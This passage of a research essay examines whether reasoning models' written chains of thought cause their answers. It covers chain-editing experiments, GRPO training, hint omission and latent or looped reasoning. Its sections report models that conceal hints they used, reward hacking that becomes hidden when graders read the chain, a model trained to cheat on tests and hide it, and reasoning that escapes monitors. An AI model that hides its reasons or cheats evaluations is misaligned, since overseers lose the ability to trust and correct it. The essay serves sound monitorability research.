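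Model A also shows that the claim that a written step caused the answer can mean two things. It can mean that the answer would have been different without the step, or that the model used the step to get the answer. The written 11 is a cause only in the second sense, because the model used it in the original run but a backup would otherwise have produced the same answer. The second sense matters more for the question of where the reasoning takes place.

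Real models often behave like Model A. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) changed the chains of nine open-weight reasoning models in seven ways. Some changes were harmless, such as rewording the chain, and others were meant to mislead, such as adding a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. The researchers used only problems that all the models had already solved, and let each model continue its own chain eight times after each change. In most cases, the models still got nearly all the problems right.

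The models had detected the errors. When the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine into the chain for one math problem, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. Normally, about 15% of the sentences in a chain expressed doubt. That share rose sharply after a change and returned to normal within about five sentences. For seven of the nine models, a wrong step also made the chains 9% to 20% longer.

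The inserted step had an effect, but the model's corrections cancelled it out, so an experimenter who looked only at the final answers would conclude that it had none.

Rewording that preserved the meaning lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the deliberate errors. It removed most of the expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style and checked their work less. Lanham and colleagues had found that rewording made little difference, but their chains were only a few sentences long, which left less room for reconsidering earlier steps. In long chains, style can affect the answer even when the mathematical content is the same.

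Macar and colleagues found further evidence that inserted text isn't a fair substitute for the model's own. They tried to steer models away from blackmail by adding sentences that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other chains had little effect on the outcome. When they resampled until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended meaning, the effect was much larger, and some kinds of sentence eliminated blackmail. So when an edit has little effect, the reason may be only that the inserted sentence didn't fit the chain.

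Model B is harder to identify in practice, because a model that follows edited text looks just like one that depended on the text all along. In the 28% of cases where the answer changed after edits beyond the commitment boundary, the model may have been ready to answer from the earlier text, but then followed the altered numbers because they were the most recent.

### When the test changes the mechanism

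In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) investigated what an edit to the chain of thought does inside the network. They had gpt-oss-20b add pairs of three-digit numbers, which it might manage with or without written steps. They put 256 chains into a standard form, in which the model solves 111 + 435 by adding 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546.

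They then changed one number, so that the text read "111 + 400 = 511, 611 + 30 =". A model that uses the changed number should write 641. Across the five steps tested, the model followed the change 39.3% of the time on average. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum from the previous step, it copied the altered sum about half the time and wrote the original sum otherwise.

Kang and colleagues infer that, at least half the time, the model had already determined its answer independently of the chain. Their evidence doesn't quite support this, because when they alter the 546 in "541 + 5 = 546", they leave the 541 and the 5 in place. The model can add them again, so it may still be getting its answer from the chain.

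Next, they let the model continue freely after an edit and sorted 60 of the results by hand:

| What the model did | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% |
| Added an unnecessary step that made the sum come out right | 10.0% |
| Reasoned with the error, then gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% |

In one case of the third kind, the model turned 252 + 175 into 252 + 500 − 325. Kang and colleagues regard the last two kinds as justification, since the model seems to be fitting the text to an answer it already has. They count the first two as reasoning, but caution that an open correction could also be a rationalisation, because a model that already had the right sum could have found the error by comparing the text with it.

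In their most important experiment, they recorded which tokens the model attended to in 20 other, unaltered sums, then made it use those attention patterns on the edited ones. On the step that adds the tens, the model followed the changed number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when it was free to adjust its attention. With patterns from 20 edited sums instead, the figure was only 14.7%.

So the edit itself made the model rely less on the number the researchers wanted to test. In an ordinary run, the model may well use that number, as Model A uses the written 11, and switch to another method only when something looks wrong. The 21.1% would then be a serious underestimate.

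The 73.3% isn't a clean measurement either. Fixing the attention patterns is another intervention, and it may force the network to use a number that it would otherwise have used less or combined with other information. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work on single forward passes that found errors in both directions. Other components sometimes compensate when researchers disable one, and altering a component that normally does little sometimes activates a route that the network wasn't using.

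The tests still have some value because their faults differ. Resampling avoids text that the model wouldn't write, and cutting a chain short adds nothing false to it. If several tests agree on a step, the result is less likely to be a side effect of one test. Bogdan and colleagues' three methods agreed to some extent. Sentences that influenced the rest of the chain in resampling also tended to receive more attention from later sentences, but the correlation was weak, at 0.22.

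### Problems that need a chain

Kang and colleagues distinguish causing an answer from justifying it. Someone asked to show their working for 4 + 7 may remember the answer and then write steps that justify it but did not produce it. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between chains that compute an answer and chains that rationalise one.

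Which kind a model writes depends largely on whether it could have answered without a chain. If it could, the steps may still influence the answer, but the model doesn't need them. If it couldn't, and it still reliably gets the right answer, the tokens must have contributed something. This difference explains many of the seemingly conflicting results. The chat model relied on its chain for algebra, where it did poorly without one, and hardly at all for science questions that it already got right. Bogdan and colleagues found influential sentences in problems that their model could only sometimes solve, while Kang and colleagues found signs of justification in three-digit sums.

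The benefits of prompting for a chain follow a similar pattern. *To CoT or not to CoT?* analyzed over 100 papers, tested 14 models, and found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, answering directly was almost as accurate as using a chain unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

A task's difficulty depends on the model. A larger model may easily do a sum that a smaller one can do only in writing, as in Lanham and colleagues' addition tests. As models improve, chains of thought may therefore stop mattering for some tasks and start mattering for harder ones that earlier models couldn't do at all.

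Scalena and colleagues found that the amount of text after the commitment boundary depended more on the model's family than on the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues had found that it depended on difficulty. Both factors could matter, since a hard problem may require a long search for the answer, while the model's family may determine how long it keeps checking afterwards. A model's training can also change how much it depends on its chain of thought.

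A model can need its chain of thought to solve a problem even if it could do without almost any single step. Suppose a model tracks five objects through 500 swaps, writing down their order after each one, and someone deletes the order after swap 250. The order after swap 249 is still in the text, so the model can easily apply one swap and carry on. The same is true of almost any other row, so a test that removed one row at a time would show nearly all of them to be dispensable. If someone deleted every row, the model would have to work out the whole shuffle in one pass, which Li and colleagues' small transformers couldn't learn to do. Only an experiment that removes many steps together can detect that the model needs the chain.

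## What reinforcement learning does to the written steps

Training partly determines how much a model depends on its chain of thought. Reasoning models learn largely from outcome rewards, which grade only the final answer. These rewards still change the written steps, because training reinforces the whole chain along with the answer.

### One credit for every token

DeepSeek trained R1 with a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many other projects have since adopted. The model writes several answers to the same problem, each with its own chain, and a program scores each answer, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The method then turns each score into a credit:

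credit = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average score is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets a credit of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of a correct chain more probable in the contexts where they occurred, and those of a wrong chain less probable. Every token in a chain gets the same credit. In a correct chain, the tokens of "Hmm, okay" get +1.73, the same as those of the step that solved the problem. If a wrong chain has forty sound steps and one error, the tokens in all forty-one steps get −0.58.

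Useful steps become more common because the noise in these crude credits averages out over many attempts. Suppose the model checks its work in half of its chains, and that it solves the problem 40% of the time when it checks and 10% when it doesn't. Its overall success rate is 25%, and the standard deviation of its pass/fail reward is 0.433. Chains with checking get an average credit of (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +0.35, and chains without it get −0.35. The model gradually checks more often, although nobody told it to or graded the checks.

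Now suppose that half of the chains contain a phrase that doesn't affect the success rate, which is 25% with or without it. The phrase's average credit is zero, so training does not consistently discourage it. In a single group, though, it can gain credit by chance. If it appears in both correct chains and two of the wrong ones, its credits add up to 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 ≈ +2.3, and the model becomes slightly more likely to write it again. Later groups may reverse this, or they may reinforce the phrase until the model writes it regularly.

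When all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and there is no credit to assign. A model therefore learns only from problems that it sometimes solves. If it can solve a problem whatever it writes first, the reward does not consistently favor any particular content in the chain.

### Causal importance during training

One would therefore expect outcome rewards to strengthen the link between the chain of thought and the answer on some tasks and leave it weak on others. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 40 kinds of puzzles and calculations, and measured two properties of its chains before and after training.

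The first is causal importance. They cut the chain after each token, made the model answer, and compared the probability of its final answer at that point with the probability after the full chain:

causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the chain, pₖ is the probability of the answer after k tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the answer has a probability of 0.2 throughout the first half of the chain and 0.9 throughout the second, the causal importance is about 0.14 with natural logarithms. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, the causal importance is zero.

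The second property is sufficiency. The researchers removed the answer from the chain and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The chain counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times.

During reinforcement learning, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a task about rearranging matrices, the model's answers became more accurate while its chains of thought shrank to vague plans that named the operations without carrying them out.

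Like every test that cuts chains short, causal importance can miss the effect of a plan. Sufficiency penalises a chain that doesn't repeat the numbers in the question, even if the model used every step.

Yu and colleagues found stronger evidence when they trained the model again on the same tasks but made it answer immediately, without a chain. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this version was about 5 points more accurate on average. On tasks where either measure had ended high, the version with a chain was 18 points more accurate. So the model hadn't needed a chain to learn the first group of tasks, and the outcome reward had done little to encourage one.

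A chain might still have helped. Reinforcement learning can only make a model use steps more often if it already writes them occasionally, and tasks that started with low causal importance tended to end with it. For eight tasks where both measures ended near zero, the researchers first trained the model to imitate a few worked solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini. With 64 examples, causal importance reached about 0.4 by the end of the subsequent reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 without examples. Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples.

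Yu and colleagues could also raise both measures without worked solutions, by adding one of them to the reward:

reward = outcome score + causal importance

or the same with sufficiency in place of causal importance. Rewarding either one generally raised the other too, and the model ended up about as accurate as with the outcome reward alone. Two models can therefore be equally accurate when one relies on its chain much more than the other, and an outcome reward can't distinguish between them.

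A model could exploit the new reward by keeping its answer improbable until the last few tokens. But this wouldn't help another model recover the answer from the chain, so the rise in sufficiency suggests that the chains did improve. They also contained more intermediate results.

The study used small models on tasks that often didn't require a chain of thought. It shows that an outcome reward doesn't always make the written steps matter, but it provides little evidence about hard problems that a model can't solve without those steps.

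### A few choices about what to write next

Reinforcement learning produces large gains on hard mathematics problems, and much of the gain comes from changing a small share of the tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the base model Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained using GRPO. Training raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

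They then used the two models together to generate text. At each position, they gave both models the same preceding text and compared the token each ranked most probable. If the tokens matched, they sampled the next token from the base model as usual. If the tokens differed, they used the trained model's token. The tokens differed at only about 4% of positions, but using the trained model's choices there recovered 90.5% of the gain. The table compares this method with simpler changes to the base model.

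| How the base model wrote | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| By itself | 10.0% |
| Starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Starting with "Alright", with its own most probable token at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| With the trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| With "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 19 times as often as the base model did, but adding the word by rule hurt performance. In one successful solution, the trained model wrote "Wait" just after a total of 809 and then checked for double counting, whereas a rule inserts the word whether or not there is anything to check.

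The "few decisions" in the paper's subtitle amount to about 250 tokens, or four per cent of an average response. In the successful solutions that the researchers examined, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and it isn't clear which replacements mattered. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model solved as many problems as the trained one, about 61%. Training had made good solutions more frequent without increasing the number of problems the model could solve.

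Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, reached a similar conclusion by changing activations instead of words. They sorted the sentences in reasoning models' chains into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each type, they found an activation pattern that makes the base model write that kind of sentence. The base model then wrote the solutions, and where the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which pattern to add.

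For four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, steering 5% to 12% of the tokens recovered about 76% of the improvement on average across three sets of mathematics problems. For four models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's chains, steering recovered only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, whereas imitation gives it new ones.

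The patterns may contain more than a type of sentence, because the researchers optimised them to reproduce the reasoning model's next token. But the difference between the two kinds of training fits other evidence. Yu and colleagues' model relied on its chain more after imitating worked solutions. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues found in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* that, on commonsense and analytical questions, models trained by imitation relied heavily on their chains, while other reasoning models often used them to justify an answer they already had.

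These results bear on where the reasoning takes place, because the improvement from reinforcement learning lies largely in the order and choice of steps. A single pass that adds 6 and 9 may use much the same heuristics before and after training, even though the model now solves nearly twice as many contest problems. Someone who studied only that pass would miss the improvement. Reinforcement learning also seems to make the model choose its next step more reliably, and the reply about single-pass heuristics depends on that reliability.

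The hybrid of two models is also evidence for the causal claim. The base model never received the trained model's activations, so the trained model could influence its writing only through the tokens in the text. The test isn't pure, because the trained model could also supply parts of the final answer when the two disagreed. Forcing "Alright" is a cleaner test, since the trained model played no part in what followed. The word stores no result about the problem, yet it changed how often the base model solved it. Written tokens can therefore matter by steering the computation as well as by storing its results.

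The reasoning still does not happen entirely in the text, because the model chooses each next step inside a forward pass, and training improved those choices by changing the weights. Both studies also used fairly small models and mathematics problems. Developers of the leading models train them for much longer and often combine several methods. Venhoff and colleagues' method recovered only about 20% for QwQ-32B, which was trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning.

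### Hints that the chain leaves out

A word like "Alright" can change an answer without showing a reader why. Other influences never appear in the chain. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions to test how often this happens. Some prompts stated that a Stanford professor had indicated a particular answer, and others hid the answer in fake metadata. A more worrying version stated that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system and gave the answer found there.

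The researchers looked at cases where the model had used the hint and checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. Averaged over the kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For the kind that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% and 19% respectively. Chains that omitted the hint were considerably longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

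Anthropic thought more reinforcement learning might make a model depend more on its chain of thought and so state more of its reasons there. It trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems with an outcome reward. The rate at which the model mentioned hints at first rose by 63% of its starting value on one test and 41% on another. It then levelled off, and much more training didn't raise it above 28% on MMLU or 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

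When the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that picks the hinted option gets the same score whether or not it admits using the hint, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages the admission. In one experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

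Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for omissions on ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. They asked 15 leading models and one base model each question ten times.

In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no 198 times out of 200, reasoning correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. Asked instead whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it still answered no 126 times out of 200. In one of those 126 cases, its stated reason was that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

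The researchers counted a pair only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general bias towards answering yes or no on questions of that kind.

| Model | Pairs that met the criteria |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short chain | 0.04% |

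Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which left out three quarters of the hints, looks almost perfect here, but the two rates measure different things. Anthropic counted only answers that a hint had influenced, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, including the many where the model presumably had no bias to leave out. Their low rates show that this particular problem is rare in reasoning models, but they don't show that the models would mention an influence if there were one.

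These rates describe models from 2025 or earlier. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a 2026 result from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, in which training did put pressure on the chain. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its products, in which the chain was visible to the process that assigned rewards. Signs of reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by cheating on the task, rose by 26%, while words referring to it became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the chain didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

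In a comparable run where the reward process had no access to the chain, mentions of the model's hacks continued to appear there at about the same rate. This is expected if admissions don't affect an outcome reward but lower the score when the grader reads them. Training that penalizes admissions can remove them without stopping the cheating.

### What an omission shows

Suppose a professor's hint makes a model recall three facts that favour option B and overlook two that favour option C. The model writes down the three facts, weighs them and chooses B. The hint caused the answer through those facts, so the facts were causes too. A chain that lists only the facts is incomplete because it omits the hint, but its steps still helped produce the answer.

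The hint might also have determined the answer directly, without the three facts having any effect. We can't distinguish between these cases by measuring how often models mention hints, because the chain omits the hint in both. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) argues more generally that a chain can be necessary for the answer and still omit important information from the prompt.

Experiments that alter the chain can distinguish these cases. Macar and colleagues' copied chains showed that a hint can work through the text. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) studied chains in which small models hadn't mentioned the hint. Replacing the whole chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings, and in 60% in one of them. When the answer stayed the same, the model could give the hinted answer without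 its chain.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that chains often omit a hint because they are too short to list everything that influenced the network. As evidence, they had models answer the same question many times. The chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the professor's hint was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for two Llama models. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata.

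This shows that Gemma can mention the hint, but one mention in sixteen chains is weak evidence that the hint was missing from the others for lack of space. Anthropic found that chains that didn't mention the hint were longer than those that did, which also counts against this explanation, at least for the larger models.

The details of a chain can sometimes show which case is more likely. In some of Anthropic's reward-hacking examples, the model argued for the correct answer and then abruptly switched to the hinted one without giving a reason, so the argument it had written can hardly have caused its answer. In the example about the Ajay River, the written argument does lead to the answer, and the hidden leaning may have determined which argument the model found. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that such pairs could also arise because the wording of a question affects which facts a model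 recalls. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the leaning in the model's activations before the chain began.

When a chain of thought omits something that influenced the answer, that counts against the descriptive claim, because a reader can't assume the chain mentions every influence. The omission alone isn't evidence against the causal claim.

### Training for informative chains

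If outcome rewards don't ensure that the chain is connected to the answer, developers can try to train that connection directly. Yu and colleagues trained for the chain's causal importance. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used a separate training stage to reward chains for being informative about the model's subsequent output, regardless of whether the answers were correct.

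As in GRPO, the model writes several chains and outputs for the same prompt. The reward for a chain compares how probable its output is after that chain with how probable the same output is on average after all the chains in the group:

reward = ln(probability after its own chain ÷ average probability after all chains) ÷ length of the output

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average of the four is 0.3, so the reward before division by length is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.98. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after every chain, the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.8) = 0, because its probability doesn't depend on which chain the model wrote.

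A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code, so Anwar and colleagues also penalised changes in how the model responds to a given chain. A sentence that led to one kind of output before training should still do so afterwards. The model then has to improve mainly by writing different chains.

The researchers tried the method on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to cheat on programming tasks and hide the cheating. The model wrote code that passed the tests it could see but usually failed a hidden test, and its chains of thought revealed almost nothing about the cheating. The new training raised the share of correct programs from 11.2% to 48.6%. The researchers then swapped chains between the old and new versions of the model. Most of the improvement came from the chains, since the old version tended to write correct code when it continued from the new version's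 chains, even without the new training. This is strong evidence that these chains affected the output.

However, a chain can be informative about the answer without helping to cause it. As the group had pointed out in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), this happens when the chain merely justifies an answer the model has already reached. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that in models whose chains were easier to monitor, the answer tokens often attended less to the chain, while the chain and the answer both attended more to the prompt. Attention is only a rough guide to influence, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a model uses its chain just because the chain is readable and predicts the answer.

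Anwar and colleagues therefore tested separately whether the written steps influenced the answer. They called a stretch of text consequential if it changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. To find these stretches, they stopped chains at successive points and let the model continue many times from each. The table gives results before and after the new training for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. One row is for a model that had first learned to write shorter chains.

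| Model and questions | Chains with a consequential stretch | Share of stretches that were consequential | Sentences per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20B, ethical judgments | 15% → 18% | 7.3% → 4.3% | 33 → 61 |
| 20B, the same with a misleading cue | 24% → 32% | 8.6% → 5.9% | 35 → 78 |
| 120B, graduate-level science | 42% → 45% | 29.0% → 27.7% | 71 → 115 |
| 120B after shortening, graduate-level science | 37% → 42% | 26.4% → 30.7% | 24 → 35 |

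In all four cases, more chains had at least one consequential stretch after training, but the gains are small and the margins of error before and after overlap. Most of the chains also became much longer, which gives them more chances to contain such a stretch, and the share of consequential stretches fell in the first three rows. The last row is the most convincing because the share also rose there, so the extra length can't explain the whole improvement.

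## Reasoning that is done without written steps

The reply about single-pass heuristics depends on the assumption that models solve hard problems over many passes of the generation loop. This assumption becomes less plausible as models learn to solve harder problems without written steps. If a model answers a contest problem immediately after the question, there is no chain of thought where the reasoning could have happened.

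### What models can solve without a chain

Researchers measure how well a model reasons without written steps by telling it to answer immediately. They often rate the difficulty of problems by how long people take to solve them, as Redwood Research did in its study of 14 models. A model's time horizon is then usually how long people take on problems that the model solves about half the time.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs on leading models before their release. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The models AISI had tested earlier could solve only problems that would take such students up to about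 6 minutes.

Both times are estimates, and they measure human effort rather than the number of steps that must be done in sequence. Adding up a thousand numbers takes a person a long time, but a network that combines them in pairs needs only ten rounds. A student may also spend most of the 40 minutes on approaches that fail, while a model that has learned from many similar problems starts with one that works. So the increase from 6 minutes to 40 doesn't mean Astra does seven times as many steps in sequence.

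The length of the answer matters too. If a model wrote a plan of 1,729 moves without a chain of thought, each move would still be in the input when the model chose the next one. Tests therefore isolate reasoning without written steps best when the answer is a single number.

### Better prediction and deeper networks

Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without a chain when their base model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of n tokens:

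perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to the four tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is about 2.8. On average, it is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

A LessWrong post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two are strongly correlated. It also notes that OpenAI has published the relationship between its base models' perplexity and their time horizons without chain of thought.

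One likely reason for the link is that people leave out their working. A web page may contain "226 − 68 = 158" without the intermediate steps, and a model can predict the 158 well only if it does the subtraction within one forward pass. Training to predict text scores every pass separately, so it rewards this kind of internal calculation wherever the author skipped a step. An outcome reward, by contrast, is the same whether the model does the work in one pass or across many.

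The correlation doesn't show how much of the effect comes from better prediction itself. Developers usually lower perplexity by using more weights, data and computing power, and bigger networks often have more layers.

Wang and colleagues found that some changes to the architecture also help. The looped transformer, draganover's example, sends its vectors through some of the same layers more than once before it produces a token. If a model has 60 layers and runs the middle 40 twice, its vectors pass through 10 + 80 + 10 = 100 layers with no added weights. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018.

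In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used this design, also called recurrent depth, in GPT-6 Astra. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes how the news alarmed safety researchers, who feared a move towards "neuralese", reasoning in a form that people can't reliably read. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence, but wrote that the depth of its computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

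If that is right, extra depth can hardly explain all of Astra's results. GPT-4, which dates from 2023, could do little in a single pass. Astra has at most twice as many layers but solves problems that take good students 40 minutes, so it must also use its layers much better. This fits the link with perplexity, and it means the number of layers is a poor guide to what a model can do in one pass.

Astra's chains of thought are also shorter than those of earlier models, which some people took as a sign that the reasoning had moved inside the network. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, disagrees. According to the introduction to a Chinese translation on 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, Raschka thinks that stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes and so have less to correct. In OpenAI's previous generation of models, Luna needed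 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol's reasoning was hidden.

A shorter chain is weak evidence that a model is reasoning without written steps. The chain can lose half its tokens because the model no longer goes down dead ends, and still contain every result that later passes use. Tests like AISI's are better evidence because they remove the chain altogether.

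### Thousands of rounds without a token

Looping can go much further than it reportedly does in Astra. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) describes InfiLoop, a looped transformer with only 7 million weights. InfiLoop solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, and its results kept improving beyond 20,000 effective steps. A 60-layer model would need a chain of over 300 tokens to go through that many layers.

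Earlier looped models had a problem that Liu calls latent overthinking, in which a later round could overwrite a correct result and sometimes undo a finished solution. InfiLoop reduces this by keeping a running summary of its earlier states and learning how much of each new update to accept. A written chain has the advantage that later passes can't erase a token, though they may ignore or contradict it.

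InfiLoop is a small network for puzzles and is weak evidence about what a large language model would do with thousands of rounds. It does show that the reply's main idea isn't specific to text. Finding that one round of InfiLoop uses a crude rule for crossing out digits wouldn't show that the whole run lacks a general method.

### Feeding back a vector

A model can also reason without written steps by keeping the generation loop but replacing the tokens with vectors. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"). It feeds the last layer's vector straight back in as the next input, without turning it into probabilities or choosing a token. After a few such passes, the model returns to producing tokens and writes its answer.

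The vector carries results from the last layer to the first, which dots and other filler tokens can't do. Feeding back five vectors lets a 60-layer model apply up to 6 × 60 = 360 layers before the first token of its answer. A vector also has room for far more information than a token. In Llama 3 8B, it consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, compared with about 17 for a token. The network can't reliably use all of those bits, but it can keep information that choosing a single word would discard. For example, a vector can represent two approaches that look equally promising, so the model doesn't have to choose one yet. Hao and colleagues saw signs of such parallel exploration.

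A model doesn't learn this by itself. Training starts with ordinary written solutions and replaces the steps with vectors in stages, beginning with the earliest steps, until no written ones are left. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, repeated the original experiments with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and came within about a point of the published scores:

| Test | Written chain | Coconut |
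|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 42.9% | 34.1% |
| ProntoQA (logic) | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| ProsQA (logic that requires more planning) | 77.5% | 97.0% |

Coconut did much better than written steps on the planning task and clearly worse on arithmetic. These scores don't show what the vectors contained. Zhang, Tang and colleagues investigated that with larger models.

### Swapping the vectors

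In one study, researchers trained four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights to use either written chains or five vectors, then tested them on MMLU exam questions. In the most informative test, they randomly swapped the intermediate steps between questions, so a model had to answer one question after receiving the steps it had produced for another.

| Model | Accuracy with written steps: own → swapped | Accuracy with vectors: own → swapped | Answers changed: written steps | Answers changed: vectors |
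|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 52.8% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 62.3% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 74.9% | 23.1% |

Two of the models did no better than chance on four-option questions when their written steps were replaced with steps from another question, but accuracy hardly changed when vectors were swapped in the same way. Zhang, Tang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are mostly placeholders and that the network probably works out its answer without relying on them.

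That seems right for these questions, but MMLU is a poor test of whether vectors can carry reasoning, because models answer most of its questions almost as well without any chain. The researchers had taught the models to use vectors on ProntoQA's logic problems, so there was little reason for the vectors to hold anything useful about, say, law or medicine. Swapping vectors on ProsQA, where Coconut has its largest advantage, would be a better test. If accuracy stayed at 97% there, the vectors would be placeholders.

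A model that follows a chain swapped in from a different question may still have been able to answer its own question from memory, so the swap doesn't show that it needed written steps.

In a second set of experiments, Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested whether Coconut learns shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 8B with Coconut on multiple-choice questions where option C was correct about 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after normal training. They also trained the model on HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, and added a passage full of information related to the correct answer. The model scored almost 100% when the test included such passages, 13% when it had none, and nearly zero when the passages favoured a wrong answer.

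Zhang, Tang and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to the vectors because errors caused by the misleading passages rose from 20% after the first round of training, which used only written steps, to nearly 100% from the second round onward, when vectors were introduced. But the second round also gave the model more training on data where the shortcut worked. Without a comparison model trained for just as long on the same data with written steps, we can't tell how much the vectors contributed. They acknowledge that their explanation is largely speculative.

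### State without words

A vector that is fed back into the network plays the same role in the loop as a token, because it carries results from one pass to the next. None of the reply's premises depends on language, so if reasoning can take place across several passes joined by words, it can also take place across passes joined by vectors.

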